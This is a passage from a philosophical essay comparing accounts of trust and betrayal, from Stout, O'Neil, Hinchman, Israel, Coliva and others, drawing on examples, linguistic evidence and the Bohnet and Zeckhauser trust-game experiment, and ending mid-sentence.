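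### Strangers who betray

In *Betraying Trust*, Collin O'Neil (2017) disagrees with Margalit about a case almost identical to the one on the beach. You trust a stranger at an airport not to run off with your luggage while you go to the bathroom. O'Neil thinks that if the stranger knows you trust him and steals it, the theft could betray your trust even without a friendship or a promise between you.

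O'Neil argues that most accounts of trust explain why people are disposed to feel betrayed but not how they can actually be betrayed, because describing what a truster expects does not explain how her trust can place anyone else under an obligation. In his example, Andy wants to attend a conference and relies on Sara to feed his laboratory mice, though she has never agreed to do it and it isn't her job. If the mice die, his dissertation will be set back at least two years. Sara may have a duty to help him, but so may Jonathan, who also knows about the mice. Sara could also do her duty by finding someone else to feed them or by warning Andy in time. But only the person Andy trusts can betray his trust, and she can do so even if she protects his interests in some other way.

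Now suppose that Sara promises to feed the mice. She has to feed them herself, and a timely warning is no longer enough. But the promise would bind her even if Andy didn't trust her at all, so breaking it is not in itself a betrayal of his trust. O'Neil concludes that trust adds an obligation to the existing one. When Andy expects Sara to keep her promise because he thinks she is reliable about such things, he honours her with his good opinion. If she knows this, she ought to live up to it. By breaking the promise, she wrongs him and also treats his good opinion with contempt. O'Neil thinks people often mean this when they complain, "But I trusted you."

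Trusting someone honours them only in the matters they are trusted with. If Andy trusts Sara with his mice but not with his car, she wrongs him by borrowing the car without permission, but she does not betray his trust. The honour also depends on what Andy thinks of her. If he expects her to keep a promise only because she has nothing more enjoyable to do that week, his expectation does not honour her or give her anything to live up to.

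O'Neil's account seems to imply that Stout's late author did betray the editor's trust, since he broke an agreement and presumably knew that she was counting on him to keep it. Part of this disagreement may be about words. O'Neil treats a betrayal of trust and a betrayal of loyalty as different wrongs, so he can agree that the author was not disloyal. "He betrayed my trust" is also a milder complaint than "he betrayed me", and an editor might make the first without feeling betrayed herself. But for Stout every betrayal is a breach of loyalty, so he seems bound to deny that the luggage thief betrays anyone.

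In Stout's own example of a stranger who breaks faith, the robbers meet a passer-by on their way to the bank. He assures them that he has no interest in helping the police and will stay quiet, then tells the police. Stout thinks this is not a betrayal because the passer-by, unlike the driver, has no special relationship with the gang. The example is important because it is the only one of his non-betrayals in which someone deliberately turns on people who trusted him. But it is a poor test, because bank robbers have no right to anyone's silence.

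Suppose instead that a woman hiding from her violent husband asks a stranger at a bus stop not to tell anyone which way she went. He promises, then sells the information to her husband for twenty pounds. It is natural to say he betrayed her, though they knew each other for two minutes. Stout could answer that by promising, the stranger took her side against her husband and so entered a relationship that required loyalty. But the passer-by took the robbers' side against the police in the same way. If a promise can create a duty of loyalty, strangers can betray one another. Otherwise, Stout must deny that the man at the bus stop betrayed the woman, which is much harder to believe than his verdict about the robbers.

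### Keeping faith without doing what one promised

Hinchman argues that someone can fail to do what they promised without betraying anyone. In his example, Ben promises to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Then locusts descend on Ben's farm and on Albert's, which is next door. Ben spends his time fighting them off and harvests nothing for either friend. Harvesting Albert's crops during the swarm would have damaged them more than leaving them alone. Andrew lives further away, and the locusts don't threaten his crops. Ben owes Andrew an apology, though he has a good excuse. He owes Albert only an explanation. In Hinchman's terms, he has disappointed Albert's trust without betraying it.

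Hinchman thinks the difference is that people keep their promises by being faithful to a shared understanding of what the promises are for. If you promise to grill at a picnic and then grill through an unexpected thunderstorm, you have done what you said you would but missed the point of the promise. Promises let other people make plans. Albert could leave his farm because Ben had promised to look after the harvest, and he should not also have to plan for the risk that Ben will harvest in a cloud of locusts. Hinchman therefore thinks that a promise of this kind lapses when its purpose does. On his view, the promise no longer requires Ben to harvest Albert's crops, so Ben has no duty to harvest them that a weightier duty would need to override.

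On Hinchman's view, Ben, unlike the late author, did not breach trust at all. Albert trusted Ben to keep his promise, and Ben kept it, although he harvested nothing. The example shows that we can't always identify a breach by checking whether the person did the promised thing, but it doesn't show that some breaches are not betrayals.

Hinchman is much stricter than Stout about promises that people do breach. He counts forgetting a promise as betraying someone's trust, and even counts some innocent misunderstandings. In his example, a woman from the American South promises to grill at a picnic in the north, where people regularly grill in near-freezing weather. When the temperature falls close to freezing, she doesn't grill, because nobody does in such weather where she comes from. Hinchman thinks she has betrayed the trust of the person she promised, although she bore him no ill will and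 he has no reason to resent her.

This is hard to accept, because telling someone that she betrayed your trust is an accusation, and Hinchman agrees that there is nothing to accuse her of. He wants to show that trust is about giving people reasons they can base plans on, and that its failures need not be moral failures. He could make that point just as well by saying that she breached the trust without betraying it.

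### A friend's secret

All five philosophers could agree that Joanne betrayed Sally when she told Arabella Sally's dark secret, but they would give different reasons. Stout would say that Joanne shared with an outsider something the two friends were committed to keeping between themselves. Cogley would say that Joanne owed Sally good will and ought to have been moved by the thought that Sally was counting on her. For O'Neil, Joanne owed Sally her silence, knew that Sally thought her discreet, and did not live up to that opinion. If Joanne had promised to keep quiet, Hinchman would add that she was unfaithful to the understanding behind the promise. Margalit would point to the friendship itself.

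The history of the word "betrayal" may explain why sharing a friend's secret is such a clear case of it. *Betrayal and Friendship* traces the word to the idea of handing over. If I entrust something of myself to a friend, who then hands it to someone I never meant to have it, I may feel that my friend has handed me over along with the secret. This fits Joanne's case very well, and also that of the man at the bus stop, but not that of the husband who leaves his sick wife.

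Suppose the secret was about Sally's health, and Joanne told a doctor after finding Sally unconscious. If the promise was meant to protect Sally, Hinchman can say that Joanne kept faith with it by telling the doctor. The others can reach the same verdict less directly, because Joanne did not side with anyone against Sally, acted from good will, and did not break the friendship. O'Neil allows that respecting an obligation is sometimes unjustified, and that being expected to respect it may then be no honour.

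The accounts disagree if Sally instead tells her secret to a stranger on a train, who promises not to repeat it and then sells it to a newspaper. Margalit cannot count this as a betrayal, because the relationship is thin. Cogley would say that Sally and the stranger have no important relationship to rupture, and Stout would presumably treat him like the passer-by. For O'Neil, however, the stranger betrays Sally's trust if he knew that she thought him reliable, and for Hinchman his promise is enough. Ordinary judgement seems closer to O'Neil and Hinchman here. Sally was probably unwise to confide in a stranger, but that doesn't make his conduct any less treacherous.

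They also disagree about honest misunderstandings. Suppose Sally says "don't tell anyone", and Joanne tells her husband because in her family "anyone" doesn't include spouses. Hinchman would have to say that Joanne betrayed Sally's trust. Stout's definition does not mention fault, so he may have to say the same if the friends had a commitment to keep the secret strictly between themselves. Cogley and O'Neil can avoid this result. Joanne never lacked good will, and O'Neil thinks there is no insult in failing to live up to an honour one didn't know about. The same seems true if one didn't know how far the honour extended. Cogley and O'Neil are more convincing, since it would be unfair of Sally to keep calling Joanne a traitor after learning of the misunderstanding.

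### Whether the mild cases are full trust

Defenders of the link between trust and betrayal can reply that Stout's examples do not involve trust in the full sense. Cogley makes a similar reply about a customer who gets her new shirt back from the dry cleaner with a tear in it. She will be angry and disappointed but probably won't feel betrayed, and Cogley doubts that she trusted the dry cleaner in the sense that matters for betrayal. If the two had become friendly over the years and shared personal confidences, she might well feel betrayed, but only because she believed that they had more than a commercial relationship. A defender could likewise say that the editor never really trusted her author and only counted on him in a businesslike way.

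Stout answers that this would exclude some of the most interesting cases of trust, including trust in experts, the kind philosophers currently discuss most. The answer has some force, but a determined defender could accept the exclusion and describe the public's attitude to experts as confident reliance rather than trust.

More seriously, the reply makes the claim true by definition unless the defender has a separate test for full trust. Cogley's test is whether the truster believes that a relationship entitles her to the other person's good will. Hawley's definition of trust provides another test, but the editor easily passes it because she was relying on a commitment. Defenders who follow Hawley therefore cannot use the reply and must insist instead that the editor may feel betrayed by a missed deadline.

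The getaway driver raises a further problem. The gang trusts her to bring a car and to keep quiet, but she would betray them only by going to the police, not by failing to bring the car. The defender would therefore have to say that the gang fully trusts her to keep quiet but trusts her only in some lesser sense to bring the car. That is possible, but nothing in the gang's attitude to her supports it. The robbers may be equally confident that she will do both, and for the same reasons.

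Someone defending the view would do better to adopt the weaker possibility reading, which does not imply that every breach is a betrayal. The author who missed his deadline could still have betrayed the editor by sending his paper to her rival, and the defender who left the near post open could have taken a bribe. To refute this reading, Stout would need a case of trust in which no failure would be a betrayal.

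The stranger who gives the time is the best candidate for a breach of trust that is not a betrayal. Even if he lied for fun, it would be odd to say that he had betrayed anyone. But if he knew that you were trying to catch the last train out of a city under attack, and lied so that he could have your seat, "betrayed" would sound less odd. Stout's examples may therefore not refute the possibility reading, but that reading doesn't explain what turns a breach of trust into a betrayal.

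None of the five accounts requires malice. According to The New York Review of Books, Margalit thinks that betraying a faith out of conviction is worse than doing so for money, so motives can affect how bad a betrayal is even when they don't determine whether an act is a betrayal. The table compares what each account requires of a betrayer. Cogley analyses the feeling of betrayal rather than the wrong, so his entries describe when it is reasonable to feel betrayed.

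| Account | Motive | Commitment | Relationship | Loyalty | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stout | none in particular | yes, a commitment to be loyal | one that takes sides | yes, and it always excludes someone | a failure of loyalty; the definition does not mention fault |
| Hinchman | none; an innocent error is enough | yes, normally a promise or other assurance | only the understanding behind the assurance | no, but fidelity to that understanding | no blame necessary |
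| Cogley | a lack of the good will that the relationship requires | only what the relationship itself involves | an important one, such as friendship | not as a separate condition | competence; feeling betrayed by someone who has become incompetent is unreasonable |
| O’Neil | none in particular | an existing obligation, which need not come from a promise | none; strangers can betray trust | no; disloyalty is a different wrong | knowledge that the other person trusts them |
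| Margalit | none in particular, though conviction can be worse than greed | not necessarily a chosen one | a thick one, such as family, friendship or nation | yes, to the others in the relationship | breaking the relationship, not merely leaving it |

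## Betrayal where there was no trust

According to the Gospels, Jesus told his disciples at the Last Supper that one of them would betray him. That night Judas Iscariot identified him to the authorities with a kiss. Jesus expected the betrayal, so he presumably didn't trust Judas, yet Judas is probably the most famous traitor in history. As Kirton reports, Hawley uses the case to show that someone we distrust can still betray us.

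The case contradicts the claim that only people who trust can be betrayed, though not the claim that anyone who trusts can be. The first claim matters too, because philosophers have used betrayal to distinguish trust from other attitudes. If people we distrust can also betray us, vulnerability to betrayal isn't unique to trust.

Hawley's definitions allow for betrayal without trust, because she holds that distrust, like trust, involves believing that the other person has a commitment. Jesus could believe that Judas was committed to him as a disciple and would break that commitment. Kirton adds an everyday example in which a woman suspects her partner of cheating and turns out to be right. Hardly anyone would say that her suspicion meant she wasn't betrayed.

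Judas is a harder case for Stout, who argues in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* that every betrayal breaches someone's trust. He replies that people can act trustingly toward someone they distrust, as a climber does when she grabs the hand of a partner she doesn't trust. Soldiers who come out with their hands up trust the enemy not to shoot them, even if they are fairly sure it will. Stout suggests that Jesus likewise trusted Judas by making him an apostle and keeping him close, whatever he expected Judas to do.

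This works for the soldiers but less well for Jesus. The soldiers want to live and will do so only if the enemy holds his fire, so they are relying on him in Stout's sense. In John's Gospel, however, Jesus knows from the beginning who will betray him. Stout thinks that even knowledge doesn't rule out trust. You might do your share of a joint project, he says, knowing that your partner won't do his, because you don't want the failure to be your fault. But then your aim is to avoid responsibility for the failure, and you will achieve it whatever your partner does. By Stout's own definition you aren't relying on him, so you aren't trusting him either. On the usual Christian view, moreover, Jesus's death was part of the plan, so its success hardly depended on Judas's loyalty.

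Stout must also explain how people can betray countries, parties and ideals, none of which can trust anyone. He answers that a country or a party is a kind of joint project, and that a traitor breaches the trust of its other members. A citizen who has always been openly hostile to his country's values and goes to work for a foreign power is a harder case. Stout thinks he is a traitor only if citizenship commits him to the national project in a way he can't disavow. This concedes a good deal, because if everyone knew the man was hostile, presumably nobody trusted him, and Stout's answer now depends on the man's commitments rather than on trust. Stout suggests that a lone socialist who fails to live up to his principles betrays his earlier self, or that we are using the word "betray" loosely, as when we say that a gesture betrayed a secret.

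### A marriage without trust

The philosopher Eli Benjamin Israel (2025), in *Navigating Vagueness*, argues that to trust people is to rely on them to follow the rules that make up our relationship with them. In a follow-up paper, he describes a couple who have been married for decades. They stopped trusting each other, and later their love faded too. They stay together out of inertia and fear of starting again. Then the wife discovers that her husband has a girlfriend. She hadn't trusted him for years and didn't expect him to be faithful, but Israel thinks it would be reasonable for her to feel deeply betrayed, because their marriage vows still bind them and her husband has in fact betrayed her.

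This is a better example than Judas. It involves no divine plan, and Stout's distinction between conduct and attitude doesn't help much, because the wife need not be doing anything whose success depends on her husband's fidelity. She may pay her half of the bills and go to bed early. Stout could say that she trusted her husband when she married him, and that the affair breaches that old trust.

To exclude this reply, suppose that a woman's family pushes her into marrying a man she knows is a womaniser. He makes the usual vows, she doesn't believe them, and within a month he is unfaithful. She married him to placate her family, and that aim never depended on his keeping the vows. "Betrayed" may be slightly less natural here, but he has broken faith with her, and it would be strange to tell her he hasn't just because she never believed him. O'Neil holds that only a person who trusts can have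 her trust betrayed, but could still call the husband disloyal.

Distrust might make a betrayal less serious. Pamela Hieronymi imagines telling a secret to two friends, one you fully believe to be trustworthy and one you have doubts about. She claims that if both reveal it, the first betrays you more. She adds that people often protect themselves by saying they never really trusted the friend anyway. Kirton objects that she gives no argument for her claim. In his example, Yolanda strongly suspects that her partner Xavier is cheating, but she still suffers a severe betrayal when she learns that he is. Kirton thinks that if Xavier's affairs eventually stop hurting her, it is because she has become less attached to him, not because she trusts him less.

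Kirton's view suggests that the wife in Israel's example may feel very little, since she has had years to detach herself. Israel could accept this and still hold that her husband has betrayed her, because his claim is about what it would be reasonable for her to feel.

### Israel's case against Holton

The example of the couple belongs to a wider argument against Holton's claim that a readiness to feel betrayed is part of trust. Israel thinks it odd to define something by how it fails. We explain what a living organism is by its vital functions, not by what makes it ill or kills it, and he thinks a definition of trust should likewise describe trust that succeeds.

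This is reasonable advice about organisms, but it doesn't apply to everything. Calling a glass fragile, for example, means that it breaks easily. A conceptual link also needn't appear in a definition. One can define a debt as something owed without mentioning default, and it still follows that a debtor can default. Nor does Holton describe trust only by its failures, since he mentions gratitude when trust is upheld as well as betrayal when it isn't.

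Israel also asks why anyone would want trust if all it added to reliance were a chance of feeling worse. Holton's answer was that trust can improve a relationship, as when his climber prefers her companion's hand to the rope. Israel jokes that with his life at stake he would take the rope, because a companion could be distracted by a passing bird or tempted to drop him and marry his wife. This changes the example, since Holton supposed that the hand and the rope were equally reliable and so had already accounted for such risks.

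Israel uses the example of a bank to show that people can trust without being open to betrayal. You trust it to hold your money and process your payments, but its server fails and your mortgage payment bounces. You may reasonably think less of the bank's competence and move your money elsewhere, but feeling betrayed would be misplaced.

He is surely right about the server. But a server failure is normally an accident, and we wouldn't be warranted in feeling betrayed by a friend over an accident either. If the bank had secretly gambled with its customers' savings, many of them would feel betrayed, and it is much less obvious that they would be wrong. The server example doesn't affect the possibility reading. It counts against the fittingness reading only if that reading covers every failure, and the case of Tom's week in hospital already showed that it can't.

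Israel uses the couple for the other half of his argument, that feeling betrayed isn't sufficient for trust. The example is a problem for Stout but not for Holton, who never claimed that feeling betrayed was sufficient. Holton's definition also requires reliance, and the wife doesn't rely on her husband to be faithful, so Holton would agree that she doesn't trust him.

Israel also wants to separate trust from these feelings because he thinks trust is a belief. A scientist may be disappointed or even angry when the data refute her favourite hypothesis, but the evidence only requires her to change her mind, and she would be no worse a scientist if she felt nothing. If trust is a belief about what someone will do, a breach of trust should also require only a change of mind. Israel accepts that this is no problem for philosophers who think trust is a belief combined with good will or a participant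 stance, but he thinks a theory that can explain the feelings without these additions is better because it assumes less.

### A belief about the rules

On Israel's account, the truster believes that the other person will follow the norms of their relationship. Israel supports this with a story about a three-year-old boy who needs an exact daily dose of medicine. You go away on business and leave him with your friend Mel, who has detailed instructions. Then there is a shortage, and Mel finds she has only half the medicine he will need. She can't reach you or the doctor.

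Mel can no longer do what you asked. But if she decided that the shortage excused her from giving the boy any medicine, you could reasonably think that she had broken your trust, and perhaps feel betrayed. It would be different if you had trusted her to buy concert tickets and she found that they had sold out. On Israel's account, you trusted Mel to look after your son's medical needs as circumstances required, because your relationship with her demanded it. He concludes that what you entrust to someone is not a particular action. He uses "relationship" very broadly, to include the ties between colleagues, fellow citizens and even fellow human beings, each with its own norms.

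According to the follow-up paper, when someone breaks such a norm, the truster assesses, often at the same time, whether she can count on the person in the future and whether the person disregarded their relationship. Trust concerns only the first assessment. Feeling betrayed belongs with the second, as a response to damage to the relationship, and the breach of trust matters to that feeling only as a sign of the damage.

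In Israel's example, a friend waters your plants while you are away, and you come home to find them all dead. You had messaged her to water them about three times, meaning three times a week, but she thought you meant three times a day. You may be angry about the plants, but you have no reason to trust her less or to think she doesn't value your friendship. If instead she had drenched them to save herself several visits, you might conclude that she cared little about you, and then you could appropriately feel betrayed.

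Whether to trust someone and whether to feel betrayed by them are different questions, although much of the same evidence bears on both. A friend with dementia may repeat your secret because she no longer remembers that it is one. You shouldn't tell her another, but she hasn't shown any disregard for you. A brother who sold your letters to a newspaper twenty years ago may have reformed so thoroughly that you could safely lend him more, but you would still be entitled to feel betrayed by the sale.

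Israel's account also explains why some breaches warrant feeling betrayed and others don't. A husband who cancels lunch lets his wife down, but he doesn't reveal an attitude incompatible with being married to her, as he would by having an affair. Israel thinks some relationships are too thin for betrayal. If a dance partner makes unwanted sexual advances during a class, blame and deep disappointment are appropriate, but a feeling of betrayal generally isn't. But feeling betrayed is appropriate when a therapist passes on what a client told her, because confidentiality is central to their relationship.

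### Lending a teenager the car

Parents sometimes let a teenager use the car or have the house for a weekend even though they believe he may well abuse their trust. They hope that trusting him will gradually make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and Victoria McGeer's description of these parents has become the standard example. The example is hard to reconcile with the view that trusting people means believing they will do what one trusts them to do.

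Hieronymi answers that the parents don't fully trust their son and only act as if they did. Arnon Keren thinks that they do trust him, but that they have different beliefs: that he is trustworthy to some degree and that trusting him will make him more so. Stout thinks that the parents' conduct is trusting but their attitude is distrust. He admits that conduct isn't always what matters. In an example from Judith Baker, your friend is accused of being a spy, and she needs you to believe in her.

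These philosophers agree about what the parents do and largely about what they expect, but they disagree about whether this is trust because they start from different views of what trust is. The parents lack trust if it is a belief that the son will behave, but handing over the keys is enough if trust is something people do. Keren proposes that trust is still a belief, but about something else. Israel adopts this proposal and says that the parents' trust is directed at their son's potential.

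Israel suggests that the parents can't be betrayed because they expect their son to fail, at least up to a point. That can't be the whole reason, because the wife in the loveless marriage expected nothing better of her husband, and Israel insists that he betrayed her. Israel's two assessments explain the case better. In his version, the son broke an agreement not to have a girl over, but he left the house clean and admitted it straight away. He showed no contempt for his parents or for what they are trying to teach him. If he had sold the television and blamed burglars, they could feel betrayed however low their expectations had been. Israel allows for this, and adds that repeated failures would eventually wear out the parents' trust.

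Therapeutic trust is a doubtful exception to the claim that all trust can be betrayed, though according to Stout, Carolyn McLeod concedes that it may be one. Stout points out that if Judas had lived on and become a better man, his story could be a case of therapeutic trust. Jesus would have kept him close partly for Judas's own good, and Judas would still have betrayed him.

### Trust before belief

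Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, agrees with Israel that resentment and feelings of betrayal aren't part of trust, but she denies that trust is a belief. She starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some of our convictions to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. For example, we can't investigate whether the earth is very old the way we investigate when a battle took place, because all historical evidence depends on the assumption that the earth is old. Children acquire these convictions, along with language, by trusting adults before they can judge which adults are trustworthy.

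Coliva concludes from this that trust in general is a stance of unquestioning reliance, which people can take towards one another, their own memory, a textbook or a rope. She therefore wants philosophers to treat trust as basic instead of analysing it as reliance plus something else, much as Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic instead of analysing it as belief plus further conditions. On her view, promises, vows and good will are not part of trust itself, but they still matter because they help to explain what it is to be a loyal friend or a faithful spouse. A faithful spouse, for example, is in part someone whose partner relies on them without question because of their vows.

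She gives two examples to show that reactive attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. In the first, she asks her daughter to boil some water before she gets home so she can cook pasta for guests. She trusts her daughter to do it, but her daughter doesn't, and dinner is ten minutes late. She thinks it would be weird to resent this, let alone feel betrayed. In the second, a demanding parent feels betrayed by a child's poor results, although the parent never trusted the child to do well and had only expected or hoped for it.

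The pasta is a better example than the bank's server because it doesn't depend on an accident. Even if the daughter left the pan empty out of spite, it would be comic to accuse her of betrayal. Like the stranger who lies about the time, she is plausibly someone we can trust over a small matter without any real prospect of betrayal. If much depended on the pasta, it would be a different request. The demanding parent is a less useful example. Coliva says the parent wasn't relying on the child's success, so Holton would agree that there was no trust.

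She also argues against philosophers who would say that the pasta example isn't trust proper. If trust proper and everyday trust are different concepts, using one word for both can cause confusion, as with river banks and savings banks. If they are two kinds of one thing, someone must say what that thing is, and if it is reliance, then reliance was sufficient for trust after all. But a word can have a broad sense and a narrow one without causing much trouble. "Drink" can mean any beverage or only an alcoholic one, and this doesn't lead people to think that lemonade is alcoholic. A philosopher can study the narrow sense of "trust" as long as she says so.

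Coliva's and Stout's definitions lead to different conclusions about Judas. Coliva says that people who must drive a car they know to be faulty neither trust it nor rely on it to work properly, but knowingly run a risk. The same seems true of Stout's surrendering soldiers. It is certainly true of Jesus, who did not rely on Judas without question. So on Coliva's definition, as on Hawley's, Judas betrayed someone who didn't trust him.

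### Where Israel puts the link

Israel says that feeling betrayed is a response to what happens to a relationship, and that trust is only a belief. But he also says that trust requires being in a relationship whose norms guide both people. Together, these claims seem to restore much of the link between trust and betrayal.

A landlord can breach a lease whether or not his tenant believes he will honour it, just as a husband can betray a wife who expects nothing of him. But there must be a lease for the tenant's belief to be about, and anyone who has a lease can be the victim of a breach. Similarly, if trust requires a relationship with norms, then whenever one person trusts another, the other can flout those norms. This would be true because of what trust is, whatever words people used for it, so the link between trust and the possibility of betrayal would still be conceptual, although it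 would depend on the relationship.

It would also be looser than the link that Holton described. Israel's dance partners can trust each other, but he thinks their relationship is too thin for betrayal. He can still say that in all trust, the other person may wrong the truster by disregarding the norms between them. This is close to Baier's original claim that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". But the readiness reading has to be given up, because believing that people will follow the rules doesn't dispose anyone to feel anything in particular when they break them. Ana can therefore trust Tom and remain placid.

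Even here Israel keeps more of Holton's view than he seems to. In Israel's earlier paper, trusting someone to do something includes believing that they owe it to you and are accountable if they fail. Holding people answerable for what they do is the core of the participant stance. The follow-up paper assigns that stance to relationships instead of to trust, but a person who believes that someone owes her something already sees him as able to wrong her. Israel has given good reasons for removing a feeling from the definition of trust, but the person who trusts is still vulnerable because of the relationship that trust requires.

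Infants are a problem for Israel's version of the link between trust and betrayal. A baby has no beliefs about the norms of family life, so on his account it can't trust its mother, but a mother who sold her baby would clearly betray it. For Coliva, a baby's dependence on its parents is a model case of trust. But she separates trust from betrayal more thoroughly than Israel does, because she thinks people can also trust things with which they have no relationship of the relevant kind, and which therefore can't wrong them. Israel says only agents can be trusted, so he must treat a climber who says she trusts her rope as speaking loosely, while Coliva thinks climbers mean it.

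## Evidence from language and from experiments

Ordinary usage can help show whether climbers mean it literally when they say they trust their ropes, but it must be interpreted carefully, because people also say that their legs betrayed them.

The idea of handing over in the history of "betray" goes back to the Latin *tradere*, which also gave English "traitor" and "tradition". The Greek verb that the Gospels use for what Judas did means to hand over too. Mark uses the same verb when Pilate hands Jesus over for crucifixion, and hardly anyone calls that a betrayal. The German *verraten* has a different history. It belongs with *Rat*, the word for advice, and once meant leading someone to ruin with bad counsel. Yet *verraten* and "betray" now cover much the same ground, including treason and giving away secrets. If words with such different origins can end up meaning nearly the same thing,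 the origin of either is a poor guide to what betrayal is. ("Disappoint" once meant removing someone from office, which nobody takes for a theory of disappointment.)

Two modern uses of "betray" don't involve trust. A man's voice betrays him when it reveals what he hoped to hide, and a runner's legs betray her when they give way. Linguists sometimes test whether a word has two senses by using it once with both meanings. "She betrayed her country and her nervousness" sounds like a joke, which suggests that the verb has one sense for treason and another for showing one's nerves. "His friends and his knees betrayed him" also sounds like a joke, though a weaker one. The speaker is pretending that his knees owed him their support, which works only because betrayal normally involves owing somebody something. These uses show that "betray" doesn't always imply trust, but they don't show that a body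 part can wrong someone.

The verb "trust" can take a person and an object together without sounding like a joke, as in "She trusted her partner and her rope." A painter who says he doesn't trust a cracked ladder isn't being poetic either. This counts against treating talk of trusting ropes as a metaphor, though "trust" may also have a narrower sense that applies only to people, just as "drink" can refer specifically to alcohol.

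The painter's remark also weakens one of Hawley's arguments. She says that nobody distrusts a table for failing to tell the time because the table has no commitment to tell it, but the ladder has no commitments either. The difference seems to be that ladders are supposed to hold people, whereas tables aren't supposed to tell the time. Making a commitment may be only one way that a person or thing comes to be supposed to do something. Hawley could reply that the painter merely doubts the ladder rather than distrusting it, but she would then need a reason to dismiss what we say about ladders as loose talk while treating our silence about tables as evidence.

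In one English idiom, to trust someone is to expect them to do something wrong. People say "Trust Tom to forget the keys" when Tom has forgotten them again. The remark means that his forgetting was predictable, and it would be absurd to add that he betrayed the speaker's trust by forgetting them. However, the idiom is ironic, and irony usually depends on the word's ordinary meaning.

### Hertzberg on the grammar of trust

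In *On the Attitude of Trust* (1988), the Finnish philosopher Lars Hertzberg distinguishes trusting from relying more sharply than everyday English does. He follows Wittgenstein in treating the difference as one of grammar, which in this sense concerns what it makes sense to say with a word and what would count as a reason for saying it.

A manager relies on an accountant for particular purposes and because of what she knows about him, and she remains the judge of whether he is up to the job. Hertzberg describes people who rely on someone as looking down at him from above, and people who trust someone as looking up from below and letting him teach them what the world is like. This image of trust suits a small child particularly well, because he is still learning from his teacher what checking is and so can't check whether she is reliable. It makes little sense to ask him for his grounds for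 trusting her.

This contrast may explain why the failures feel so different. If the accountant gets the sums wrong, the manager has misjudged him and should change her opinion. A child whose father deceives him hasn't misjudged anyone, because he wasn't making a judgement, so the fault lies entirely with the father.

Hertzberg would probably reject a sharp choice between a conceptual link and a verbal one, because for a follower of Wittgenstein, a concept consists in the rules for using a word. But these rules differ from the habit of saying "flock" for sheep, since a speaker who breaks them leaves hearers wondering what he means instead of just sounding foreign.

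This is persuasive as an account of children and teachers, but it fits the ordinary verb "trust" less well. People trust an accountant with their tax return but not with their children, and if asked why, they will mention twenty years of correct returns. Their trust has limits and grounds, so on Hertzberg's contrast it looks like reliance. The idea of trusting without grounds also doesn't confine trust to people. Coliva draws on the same work by Wittgenstein and extends unquestioning reliance to ropes.

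Experimental philosophers, who survey the public about philosophers' examples, have studied knowledge and blame at length but seem to have published little on whether ordinary speakers distinguish trust from reliance, as Hertzberg does. A useful study would describe the same failure using "trust" and then "rely on", for both a person and a piece of equipment, and ask participants what the speaker could reasonably complain about. Until someone runs such a study, claims about what sounds right depend largely on the intuitions of philosophers, many of whom already have a theory of trust.

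### Three tests

If the link between trust and betrayal is conceptual, denying it should produce a contradiction. The link should also hold in translation and when speakers avoid the word "betray".

"She owes me fifty pounds, but nothing would count as her failing to pay" is a contradiction. "I trust my dentist, but if she let me down I'd shrug and find another" is consistent, which counts against the readiness reading. "I trust Sam to bring the ice, but it would be silly to feel betrayed if he forgot" is also consistent, as we would expect if the fittingness reading holds only for some failures. The possibility reading does better, because someone who says "I trust Sam with my secret, but nothing he did with it could wrong me" will be expected to explain himself. He may be able to, for example if he thinks he has treated Sam so badly that he has lost any right to complain. An explanation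 would not remove a real contradiction, so even this example supports only a strong presumption that trust brings vulnerability, not a proof.

German supports the distinction between trust and reliance less well than its vocabulary first suggests. It has *vertrauen* for trusting and *sich verlassen auf* for relying, but Germans also use *sich verlassen auf* when talking about their closest friends, and they use another verb, *trauen*, for both people and ladders. They also speak of *Vertrauen enttäuschen*, disappointing someone's trust, which an English reader of Baier would not expect, because she links disappointment with reliance and betrayal with trust. Without its reflexive pronoun, *verlassen* means to abandon, so if word associations were a guide to concepts, a German philosopher might conclude that reliance exposes people to desertion.

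Swedes use *lita på* both for trusting a friend and for relying on the brakes. Their verb *svika* covers both betraying and letting down, so it can replace Baier's phrase "betrayed, or at least let down", although Swedish has a separate verb, *förråda*, for treason. Swedes also use *svika* for legs that give way. French and English speakers can likewise say that a runner's legs betrayed her, while German speakers say only that they failed.

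The pairing of "betray" with "trust" and "disappoint" with "rely" therefore doesn't translate well, and to that extent the link is verbal. But in all four languages, a woman whose friend has sold her letters can complain that he wronged her, while a man whose ladder has broken can't complain that the ladder wronged him. These are neighbouring European languages whose speakers have been translating one another for centuries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with Japanese or Yoruba would be.

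Avoiding the word "betray" gives a clearer result, which is that the difference between the friend and the ladder does not come from the word. The woman can tell her friend that he knew the letters were private, promised to keep them safe, and sold them anyway. This complaint leaves out nothing important, and nobody could sensibly make one like it to a ladder.

But the complaint doesn't mention trust either. The bride who never believed her husband's vows could make one just like it. The paraphrase preserves the obligation, so it supports a conceptual link between betrayal and what people owe each other. It supports a link between betrayal and trust only if trusting someone involves taking him to owe you something, as Hawley and Israel think. A philosopher who accepts Coliva's broader notion of trust can agree with everything the woman says to her friend.

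### What people demand before trusting a stranger

Economists have tried to measure how much people mind betrayal by looking at the odds they accept. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) recruited 145 students in the Boston area and gave 85 of them a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. In the Trust game, a stranger decided the outcome of the gamble. She could give both of them $15, or take $22 for herself and leave the first player with $8. The Risky Dictator game had the same possible payoffs for both people as the Trust game, but a lottery decided the outcome. The Decision problem also used a lottery, but there was no second person.

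The experimenters asked participants how likely the $15 would have to be before they would give up the certain $10. They then compared each answer with the actual probability. In the Trust game, this was the share of strangers in that session who had chosen the equal split. In the other two versions, it was a probability the experimenters had sealed in an envelope beforehand. Anyone who had demanded more than the actual probability received the $10, and everyone else took the gamble. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, because their answers decided only whether they took the gamble and not its odds.

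| Version | What decides the outcome | Number deciding | Mean probability demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | a stranger's choice | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Risky Dictator game | a lottery; a second person receives money | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Decision problem | a lottery; no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Participants demanded much better odds from a person than from a lottery. (Only 9 of the 31 strangers chose the equal split, so their caution was justified. The experimenters set the lotteries at the same 29%.)

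The mathematics behind the design is simple. Let p be the probability at which someone is indifferent between the certain $10 and the gamble, and write U for how much an outcome is worth to her. Then

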